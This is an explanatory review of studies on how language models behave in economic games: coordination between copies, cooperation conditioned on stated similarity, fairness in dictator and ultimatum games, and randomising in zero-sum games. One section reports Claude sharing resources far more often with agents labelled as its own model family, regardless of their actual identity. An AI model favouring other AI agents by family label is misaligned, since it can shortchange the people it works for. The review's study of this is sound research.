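In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses its own favourite with probability 3/5, which makes the other player indifferent between the two options. If the row player picks A three-fifths of the time, the column player averages 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from A and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from B. Both players pick A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and both pick B with the same probability, so their choices differ slightly more than half the time. Each earns 1.2 on average. If both pick A, they earn 3 and 2, so even the player who prefers B does better than by randomising.

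The researchers scored each pair on its combined payoff. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players follow the same rule). A score of 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. In the example, the equilibrium total is 2.4 and the best total is 5, so a pair that averaged 3.7 would score (3.7 − 2.4) / (5 − 2.4) = 0.5. For totals below 2.4, the divisor is instead the distance from 2.4 to the worst total, 0.

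Gemini scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the battle of the sexes. The open-weight models varied much more. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game, while most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Model size was a poor predictor of scores. In games with two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B, the largest open-weight model, averaged 0.24, while Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.36.

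A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of superrationality. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who choose by coin toss would total 4.5 on average, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation. They would score about 0.63, higher than Luna and most of the open-weight models. Sinishaw and colleagues also report only games in which the models knew who they were playing, so it is unclear how much knowing this helped.

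### When copies have to choose differently

The open-weight models did worst in anti-coordination games, in which both players gain by choosing different actions. Three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. In the battle of the sexes, where two copies earn nothing if each chooses its own preferred option, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88.

Reasoning alike is a handicap in these games, because two copies that reach the same definite answer collide every time. The best rule they can share is to toss a coin, which makes them differ half the time. In a simple two-action game, this is the equilibrium, with a score of 0. Hofstadter described a larger version, in which twenty people can each claim a billion dollars but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims. Any definite answer that they all reach fails. The best shared rule is to claim with probability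 1/20, which produces exactly one claim only about 38% of the time.

Copies can do better only if something distinguishes them. Sinishaw and colleagues write that their copies had no player index to break the tie, yet they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Two players in identical positions could hardly achieve that, so Luna probably used the numbering or the layout of the table. A rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would be enough. The open-weight models could have avoided their failure if they had the same information.

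A preference for whichever option comes first could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers rotated the labels to guard against this, but don't specify whether both copies saw the same order. If both copies saw the same order and always picked the first option, their choices would match every time. They would do perfectly in a coordination game, as badly as possible in an anti-coordination game, and score about 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma by both cooperating in half the rotations. Akata and colleagues had dropped several small open models because of this bias toward the first option.

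Sinishaw and colleagues also formed two teams of two or three copies each. With two actions to choose from, most of the open-weight models scored below 0 in three of the six types of team game. In two of those three, group members need to make different choices, but copies that reason alike tend to make the same one. In the "best shot" game, one player's effort can benefit everyone, so it is wasteful for all of them to make the effort. In the congestion game, everyone loses when too many players use the same resource.

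This doesn't explain the low scores in the third, a coordination game that rewards the two teams for dividing their choices in similar proportions. The researchers suggest that the number of possible divisions makes teammates harder to predict. Three players can divide themselves between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten. With three actions, nearly all the scores were below 0. The exception was a game in which each team needs a certain number of members to choose a particular action, where scores ran from −0.02 to 0.24. The researchers left Gemini and Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether the models that did best at anti-coordination can also do it in larger groups.

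### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Different models, or copies with different instructions, are only partly alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each model was told to maximise its own points and that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in the earlier experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

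| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from 0% to 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rose from 0% to 100% over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stayed at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions throughout, with a slow rise |

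The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at similarity levels between 60% and 80%. Each point is based on only ten answers, so Claude's peak is seven cooperative choices out of ten.

In many of the written explanations, the similarity score serves as the probability s that the other player will make the same choice, and the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2 points with probability s and nothing otherwise, or 2s on average. Defecting always earns 1 point, so cooperation is better when s is above one half. In a few explanations, a player that doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one instead. Defecting then earns s + 3(1 − s) on average, which raises the threshold to three quarters.

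The researchers built a new kind of equilibrium from this reasoning, in which no player gains by changing strategy if each of the others makes the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players choose the best strategy that they can all share. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection earns T if the other player stays put and P if it switches too. Cooperation is therefore stable when R ≥ (1 − b)T + bP, or

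b ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is the condition under which grim trigger sustains cooperation in a repeated game, with similarity in place of the chance of another round. A causal decision theorist would reject the argument because defecting here is only a sign that the other player is defecting now, whereas in the repeated game it makes the other player defect later.

The formula predicted several of the results. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made little difference to the models' choices. Adding 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperates lowers the threshold to 20%. With bonuses of 3 and 7 points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10–30%. When Gemini had more room to reason, its cooperation jumped sharply near 50% similarity instead of rising gradually.

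GPT-5.4 mini and Claude sometimes drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. At 100% similarity, they argued that defection is dominant, that an identical player would see this too, and that both players would therefore defect. They used the similarity to predict the other player's move after choosing their own, while Hofstadter uses it to rule out the unequal outcomes before choosing. These were small models and may not be typical of their developers' other models. The paper cites Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory.

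### Wording, noise and larger groups

Some models chose very differently when the prompt said "20% different" instead of the equivalent "80% similar". With the difference wording, Claude defected at every level of difference, and Gemma cooperated only at 0%. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated some of the time when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable.

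The models also relied too readily on uninformative scores. In one test, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how a player reasons. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the score, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%.

Cooperation was harder to achieve in a three-player public goods game. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. The researchers point out that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both other players will match your choice, but this does not justify contributing less. Contributing leaves you half a point worse off and gives each of the others half a point, so you break even if just one of them also contributes, which keeps the threshold at 50% similarity.

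To test whether similarity could work in practice, the researchers calculated similarity scores from the models' actual answers to sets of test questions, then had the models play each other. Questions about morality or personality produced high scores, and the players gained 71–73% of what full cooperation would have added. On questions from a very difficult academic exam, the models' answers differed so much that they nearly always defected. But when the models read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and rated their similarity themselves, they gave high ratings and cooperated much more.

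The researchers rank the morality and personality versions second among the arrangements tested, behind contracts and just ahead of mediation. This ranking is too high because it compares their results in the prisoner's dilemma alone with averages over four games, including the difficult public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation achieved 83% and repetition 77%, both better than similarity.

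### Favouring one's own model family

In these games, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate with a copy, but a model might also simply treat its own kind better. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo tested how five models treated other AI agents in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026), using seven realistic work settings, such as sharing a queue for computer time or responding to a struggling colleague. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards agents from their own family, while xAI's Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards copies of itself. Averaged over the settings, the gaps were at most 13 percentage points.

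In one setting, where agents needed the same resources, the researchers swapped the agents' labels. Claude shared 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with an Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude rarely mentioned the other agent's identity when it explained its choices. It usually said that sharing with a supposed Claude was efficient and that refusing a supposed outsider let it focus on its own task.

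The label swap shows that the other agent's name mattered more than its behaviour, but the reason is unclear. Claude may favour its own family, or it may expect an agent that reasons as it does to be more trustworthy. Claude showed almost no bias in two of the seven settings, and in a third the gap disappeared when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test.

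## Fairness in dictator and ultimatum games

When language models play the dictator, the most common result is an even split, while people give away 28% on average. A model that cooperates with its copy or signs a contract may have worked out that it will earn more by cooperating, but that can't explain giving in the dictator game, where the dictator gets nothing back.

In the dictator game, the amount a player gives measures generosity towards someone who has no say in the split. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's offer can reflect both generosity and caution, because the responder can refuse it. The responder's refusals measure how much money a player will give up to avoid an unfair split. Models often look fair in one of these three roles and selfish in another, so a single fairness score would be misleading.

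### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple way to put such choices into numbers. A player's utility is their own money minus a penalty for any gap between the players. If you receive x and the other player receives y, your utility is

x − α(y − x) if you have less, and

x − β(x − y) if you have more.

The parameter α measures your dislike of having less, and β your dislike of having more. Researchers often call them "envy" and "guilt".

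Suppose a proposer offers you a share s that is less than half. If you accept, you get s and end up 1 − 2s behind, so your utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If you refuse, both players get nothing and your utility is 0. Accepting is therefore at least as good when s ≥ α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

The smallest acceptable share is one quarter when α is 0.5 and one third when α is 1, and it stays below one half however large α is.

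Each dollar a dictator gives away costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two dollars, so giving is worthwhile only if 2β is greater than 1. A dictator with β above 0.5 gives exactly half, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. An even split therefore shows only that β is at least 0.5. A gift of more than half doesn't fit the formula, because it costs the dictator money and leaves the dictator with less than the recipient.

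An estimate of α or β summarizes choices and is useful if it predicts other choices, but it is not evidence of a feeling. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that "guilt" is a poor name for β even in people, because β applies to anyone who is ahead, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Estimates from different formulas are also hard to compare, because when a formula leaves out one motive, the effects of that motive will be included in the estimate of another.

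The formula also assumes that players value their own money, which is doubtful for a language model. If the model gives its own payoff little weight, even a slight tendency towards equal division will lead it to split evenly, and β will look large.

### Early results and personality prompts

The first experiments used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. In 2023 Brookins and DeBacker found that it divided money more fairly than people do in the dictator game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists this among many results in which models were fairer or more cooperative than people. Also in 2023, Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5 to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It followed these instructions to some extent but responded poorly to its partner's moves, sometimes cooperating more with defectors than with cooperators.

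Other researchers gave models personality prompts in dictator games with two fixed options. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models told "You only care about fairness between players" usually picked the option with the smaller gap between payoffs, and models told to care only about their own payoff picked the one that paid them most. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) reports that all three models tested followed an assigned preference for equality or self-interest every time. These results show that a model can act out a preference described in its prompt, but not how it behaves without one.

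Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B divide $100 with an anonymous recipient. The model gave 46.4% with no personality prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish". It thus gave almost as much by default as it did with the generous prompt, and even with the selfish prompt it gave nearly as much as the average person.

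### Gifts under neutral rewording

An even split would tell us little about the model if it depended on one particular wording. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator's instructions and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They also tested eight amounts, eight units and eight system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message).

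The eight models tested were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most typically split the money evenly. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an even split, they often gave away more than half. Qwen was the only model that leaned towards keeping more.

The models differed greatly in how stable their gifts were. Claude and DeepSeek almost always stayed close to an even split. Gemini's gifts changed with small differences in wording. For example, it gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. No fixed α and β can produce either an increase or a decrease in the share as the sum grows, because multiplying all the money by ten multiplies every term in the formula by ten and leaves the best share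 the same.

Longer system prompts also affected generosity. DeepSeek's own prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. The effect on Llama is unclear, because Einwiller and colleagues list it both among the models that shifted and among those that did not.

The wording of the ten versions of the prompt may have encouraged sharing. One version told the model to "decide how to distribute" the money between itself and a participant, which suggests that both should get some. Even if all ten are neutral about how much to give, they may still present the task as dividing money fairly.

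*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on open-weight models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In ordinary dictator games, most models split the money almost evenly, and the estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than is typical of people. When the researchers disguised the same decision, for example as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Personality prompts had a weaker effect.

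### Offers that the other player can refuse

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on proposers. Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in an ultimatum game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times but discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

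The table gives the average share offered to the responder. The first column contains published figures, and the others are approximations calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Model | All cases | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | Advising a person, to an AI | Advising a person, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 7% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 28% | 20% | 43% | 3% |
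| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 94% | 73% | 3% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 52% | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 50% | 83% | 61% | 63% |

Llama 3.3's overall average of 44% is close to the human average of 40%, but it combines very different results. When playing for itself against another AI, the model gave away nearly everything, and when advising a person who faced an AI, it recommended offering almost nothing. A stable dislike of inequality would not disappear when the money belonged to someone else. A simpler explanation is that a model has no use for its own money but treats a client's money as worth keeping.

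DeepSeek's offers make more strategic sense. It offered people about half and advised a client to offer an AI only 10%, which is reasonable if people refuse poor offers and an AI accepts them.

Araujo and Uhlig describe GPT-5 mini as the closest to the rational benchmark, but that benchmark assumes the responder accepts any positive amount. By the formula above, anyone with α greater than about 0.04 would refuse an offer of 4%. A client who followed the model's advice when playing another person would probably get nothing.

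DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. The share Llama 3.2 offered fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed as a share of the sum, and Gemma's rose.

The researchers suggest that training models to please human raters made some of them too generous. The answer format may also have contributed. Models had to give an amount to "keep" and an amount to "distribute", but the question used "distribute" for the whole sum, so a small model could have entered most of the money under "distribute" by mistake. Affonso, who used a different prompt, found no such extremes among Anthropic's models.

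### Accepting a poor offer

As responders, language models tend to accept less than people do. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with human data. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people as dictators, but every model except DeepSeek would accept less than people as a responder. An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), had found the same pattern, with a stronger aversion than people have to getting more than the other player (β) and a weaker aversion to getting less (α).

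Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both parameters for Google's Gemma 7B. They had the model play as proposer and responder with pots of 2 to 10 units, and ran each set-up 100 times.

| | α (dislike of having less) | β (dislike of having more) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.454 | 0.542 |
| Typical human estimates, as cited by Corazzini and colleagues | 0.6–1.0 | 0.2–0.3 |

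These numbers don't fit Gemma's reported behaviour. With α at 0.454, Gemma should refuse any offer below about 24%, but it accepted any positive offer.

The size of the pots may explain the discrepancy. Offers came in whole units, so the smallest positive offer from a pot of 4 is 25%. If we assume the model is indifferent between accepting and rejecting that offer, the formula gives α = 0.5. The same method gives 0.125 for a pot of 10. Averaged over pots of 3 to 10, a responder who never refuses anything would appear to have an α of 0.34. The lowest offer a model accepts only sets an upper limit on α, so Gemma's true value could be zero.

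The estimate of β is also doubtful, because Corazzini and colleagues based it on Gemma's ultimatum offers, and even a selfish proposer offers a large share if it fears rejection. A dictator game would have removed that motive.

Three studies with different models found that models give generously and accept poor offers, so this general pattern is more reliable than the specific numbers. An average refusal rate can still be misleading. When Bin Tareaf gave twelve models a fixed schedule of offers, only one refused exactly the offers for which refusing gave the higher payoff.

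### Emotion and costly punishment

People refuse unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models do the same. They had models respond to all 47 whole-dollar offers below half the pot, for pots of $5 to $15. They induced an emotion either by describing it in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity as it wrote.

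Sadness and disgust made most of the models refuse offers more often, including the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that the researchers studied most closely. One version of Olmo 3 7B was an exception. Sadness also made models that reasoned before answering give more as dictators, as it does with people in some experiments.

Tak and colleagues note that the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are well represented in training data. A model told that it is sad may be acting out what it has read about sad people. Models prompted with an emotion often reasoned from it, in effect arguing that someone who feels this way would choose that option. This explanation works less well for the changes to internal activity, because they did not involve telling the model how to feel. The effects of those changes were weaker and less reliable overall.

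In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied punishment by a third party. A dictator divided 30 points with a receiver, and an observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 participants simulated with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

All four models punished more than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, but their punishment changed little after that. They were also less sensitive to the price than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, were closer to people in how they responded to price.

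Before deciding, participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Removing this step reduced punishment among both people and models, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger reduction than people did. The experiment shows that producing the rating changes the choice. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that emotion guides models' decisions, because a very negative rating stays in the model's context, and punishing the dictator is a natural continuation of it.

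Placing little value on their own points could explain both why some models punish a 16:14 split on someone else's behalf and why others accept almost any offer made to them. Such a player wouldn't mind giving up points to punish, and accepting a poor offer would at least leave both players with something.

### Fairness in written reasoning and internal activity

Models often mention fairness in their written reasoning, but this is weak evidence when the prompt has recommended cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro play two market games over several rounds. In one, players bid for shares of a fixed resource. In the other, they chose how much to produce, and producing more made the market less profitable for everyone.

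The copies moved to the Nash equilibrium when they were told to maximise only their profit in the current round. Two copies given a cooperative prompt in the bidding game lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. The researchers report that fairness was central to the copies' reasoning. They modelled fairness with one term for the other players' payoffs and another that penalises differences between players' actions.

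The cooperative prompt included an explanation that lowering bids together would benefit everyone, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. In the published reasoning, the model justifies its low bid by its own profit, which had risen from 0.50 to 0.566. Players in these games don't divide a sum of money, so the results provide little evidence about why a dictator gives half.

Zhang and colleagues instead studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected 2,048 features whose activity consistently differed between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, then altered that activity to see whether the gifts changed.

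The researchers sorted some of the features by whether they were more active on multi-step reasoning problems or on quick associative judgements. With the generous prompt, setting the reasoning-related features to their "selfish" values cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.0 for the features related to quick judgements.

The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could apply without a personality prompt. Pushing the model in the generous direction raised its gifts in the dictator game and its contributions in a public goods game. In the ultimatum game, the model offered more as proposer and demanded more as responder. In the trust game, the amount it sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% of its endowment, while the opposite push reduced it to 2.8%. The adjustment hardly affected answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't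 just making the model write larger numbers.

This is good evidence that one set of internal features can influence how the model plays several games, but it doesn't show that the model is generous by default. Without any adjustment, the model gave almost half its money in the dictator game but sent far less than people do in the trust game, where the money sent grows and the other player can return some of it.

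### Preference, habit or recollection

A model that prefers equal outcomes should show that preference in other decisions too. Llama 3.1's low figure in the trust game is evidence against such a preference, and so are the results of *Fair Like Us?* (2026). In that study, models and people could swap their bundle of goods for someone else's after learning how much the others valued each bundle. A substantial share of people made swaps that helped only the other person. Most of the models never did, though they chose swaps that helped both sides more often than people did.

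Li and Shirado found that reasoning also reduces generosity in the dictator game. This is hard to explain if the even split reflects a settled preference, unless reasoning changes what the model values.

A trained habit of giving answers that sound fair fits more of the evidence. Cook and colleagues point out that developers train models on human ratings, which reward answers people find agreeable. They found that fairness appeared when a question was obviously about sharing and weakened when the question was framed as a currency exchange, as we would expect from such a habit. Some models in *neuralFOMO* (2025) gave ethical reasons while consistently choosing whichever option put them furthest ahead of the other player, so fair language doesn't guarantee a fair choice.

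The habit may also depend on the games being hypothetical. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that models are far more generous than people in hypothetical games, where they lose nothing by giving. In its own experiments, OpenAI models tended to copy the pattern of sharing they had seen their group follow, even when it favoured outsiders. This looks more like following a norm than acting on a fixed preference.

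Recall of the economics literature is the weakest explanation for the dictator results, although Cook and colleagues did see models mention that literature in their reasoning. A model repeating the textbook prediction would give nothing, and one repeating the human average would give 28% of the money. Recall could more easily explain why models split the money evenly as ultimatum proposers, because an equal split is the most common human offer in that game.

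The evidence therefore favours a habit, but none of these studies compared the same model before and after training on human ratings, which would be the most direct test. An easier test is to change the value of a gift. If each dollar given is worth $4 to the recipient, giving 20% equalises the payoffs, and a dictator who dislikes inequality should give that much if β is above 0.2. If each dollar is worth only 25 cents to the recipient, equality requires giving 80%, and only a dictator with β above 0.8 should give anything. A model that gives half in both cases is following a rule about splitting the money, regardless of the final payoffs. Zhang and colleagues included both multipliers but used them to test their internal adjustment.

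### What people expect of a model that divides their money

A user may not want a model acting on their behalf to split money evenly. Someone who would have given away 28% of £10, the human average, loses another £2.20 if the model gives half. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples of 1,153 people in the UK and 1,505 in the US what they consider appropriate in this situation.

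The British participants rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game, from giving nothing to giving all of it. One group judged a human dictator and the other a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The rating scale ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the results reflect what people think others approve of.

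Both groups rated the equal split highest. But for gifts between £0 and £7, the model received lower ratings than a human who gave the same amount. The difference was 0.21 for a gift of £4 and 0.20 for the equal split. Since the model was rated lower even when it split the money equally, people may object to the delegation as well as the amount.

Judging refusals in an ultimatum game, the American participants found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it directly. They thought it significantly more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a human's only when the offer was above half. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that the difference would be largest for low offers. People may suspect that an unusually generous offer from a model is a mistake and feel it would be wrong to profit from it, but Niszczota and Antoniou did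 not ask participants for their reasons.

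## Competitive games that call for randomising

In zero-sum games, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Neither player has a reason to cooperate, and the safe strategy is to choose moves at random with the right probabilities.

### An uneven game of matching pennies

Suppose the row player wins 3 points if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ.

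| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let p be the probability that the row player shows heads. If the column player shows heads, the row player averages 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. If the column player shows tails, the row player averages −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. The column player will choose whichever gives the row player less, so the row player does best by making the two averages equal. Setting 4p − 1 = 1 − 2p gives p = 1/3, and the row player then gains 1/3 of a point per round on average, whatever the column player does.

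The row player shows heads only a third of the time, even though heads can win three times as much as tails. Showing it more often would lead the column player to show tails. As in the battle of the sexes, the right mix for one player depends on the other player's payoffs.

Researchers use three measures to judge how well someone plays such a game. The simplest is how far the player's choice frequencies lie from the equilibrium. A row player who shows heads half the time, when the equilibrium is a third, is about 17 percentage points off. But frequencies don't reveal patterns. Repeating heads, tails, tails gives the right frequencies, and an opponent who notices will win every round. Researchers therefore also test whether each choice depends on earlier ones.

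Exploitability measures both kinds of mistake by how much an opponent who always makes the best reply would gain compared with the equilibrium. If the row player tosses a fair coin, the column player can always show tails, which cuts the row player's average from 1/3 to 0, so the exploitability is 1/3. A row player who repeats heads, tails, tails loses a point every round to such an opponent, so the exploitability is 4/3.

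*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives an extreme example from two older models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. When copies of either model played ordinary matching pennies for 50 rounds at temperature zero, both players alternated between heads and tails in step. Each played heads exactly half the time, but the same player won all 50 rounds. A model at temperature zero can't randomise, but these models also alternated often at a temperature of 0.7.

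### Stating a mix and drawing from it

Language models can fail to randomise as instructed, even though they pick each word at random from a set of probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate request for each answer. When the stated probability of a "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its highest temperature made almost no difference.

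The models often calculated the right probabilities but did not follow them. In one task, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic data to gene A or gene B. All five calculated that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost always chose B. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) found the same weakness in tests of 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical tests for every distribution.

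In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six newer models in November 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. One task had no opponent, and the prompt stated the probability of choosing each of two letters. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, four chose the more likely letter every time and the other two nearly every time.

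Qwen3.8 missed the stated probabilities by 9 points on average when it answered immediately and by 18 when it reasoned first. This is probably because the model settles on an answer in its written reasoning, which leaves almost nothing to chance when it writes the final letter. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because it pushes choices towards 50/50 whatever the right mix is.

Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row while seeing their earlier ones. When the target was 50/50, five of the six models came close to it, but they did so by switching letters 80–99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. With a fair coin, about 12 of 48 would.

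Further training may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) describes models playing rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities before moving. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, did better than models trained further to be useful assistants. In some rounds, every assistant model tested was more predictable than the base models ever were.

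### Choosing the right mix in a game

To see whether the models would choose the right mix themselves, Foster used a game from a 2001 experiment on people by the economists Goeree and Holt. It is not zero-sum, but as in matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other doesn't. In units of a base prize, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

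Raising k makes Top more attractive to the row player, but the column player's payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium the row player therefore chooses Top half the time at every k, while the column player chooses Left with probability 1/k. These are the models' choices when they reasoned first:

| | Row: Top, k = 2 | Row: Top, k = 8 | Column: Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
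| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.7% | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 97.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.9% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.3% | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 50.1% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

At k = 8, all six chose the action that could win the big prize, as 96% of the people in the original experiment did. An opponent who expects this can choose Right every time.

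The near-perfect figures at k = 2 are misleading because Foster listed the two actions in both orders equally often, and the models nearly always picked whichever came first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Such a player is completely predictable, but averaging over the two orders makes it appear to choose between the actions at random with equal probability. Affonso also shuffled the options, so the same could have happened in his study, where 25 models had similar competitiveness scores (0.28 to 0.38) and seemed to play matching pennies close to equilibrium.

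The models' written reasoning shows that many of them could solve the game. In the sample that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This is not irrational for a single decision, because both actions earn the same on average if the opponent plays the equilibrium mix. But thousands of copies of a model will argue the same way, so an opponent who has met a few can predict the rest.

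### Giving the model a random-number generator

A player with a random number between 0 and 1 can easily show heads a third of the time by doing so whenever the number is below 1/3. Foster let the models request such numbers, and nearly all did so whenever the prompt stated the probabilities. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what random variation alone would produce.

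In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the generator and what mix to aim for. The last two columns below give the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game.

| Model | Used the generator at k = 4 and 8 | Opponent's gain without it | Opponent's gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
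| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

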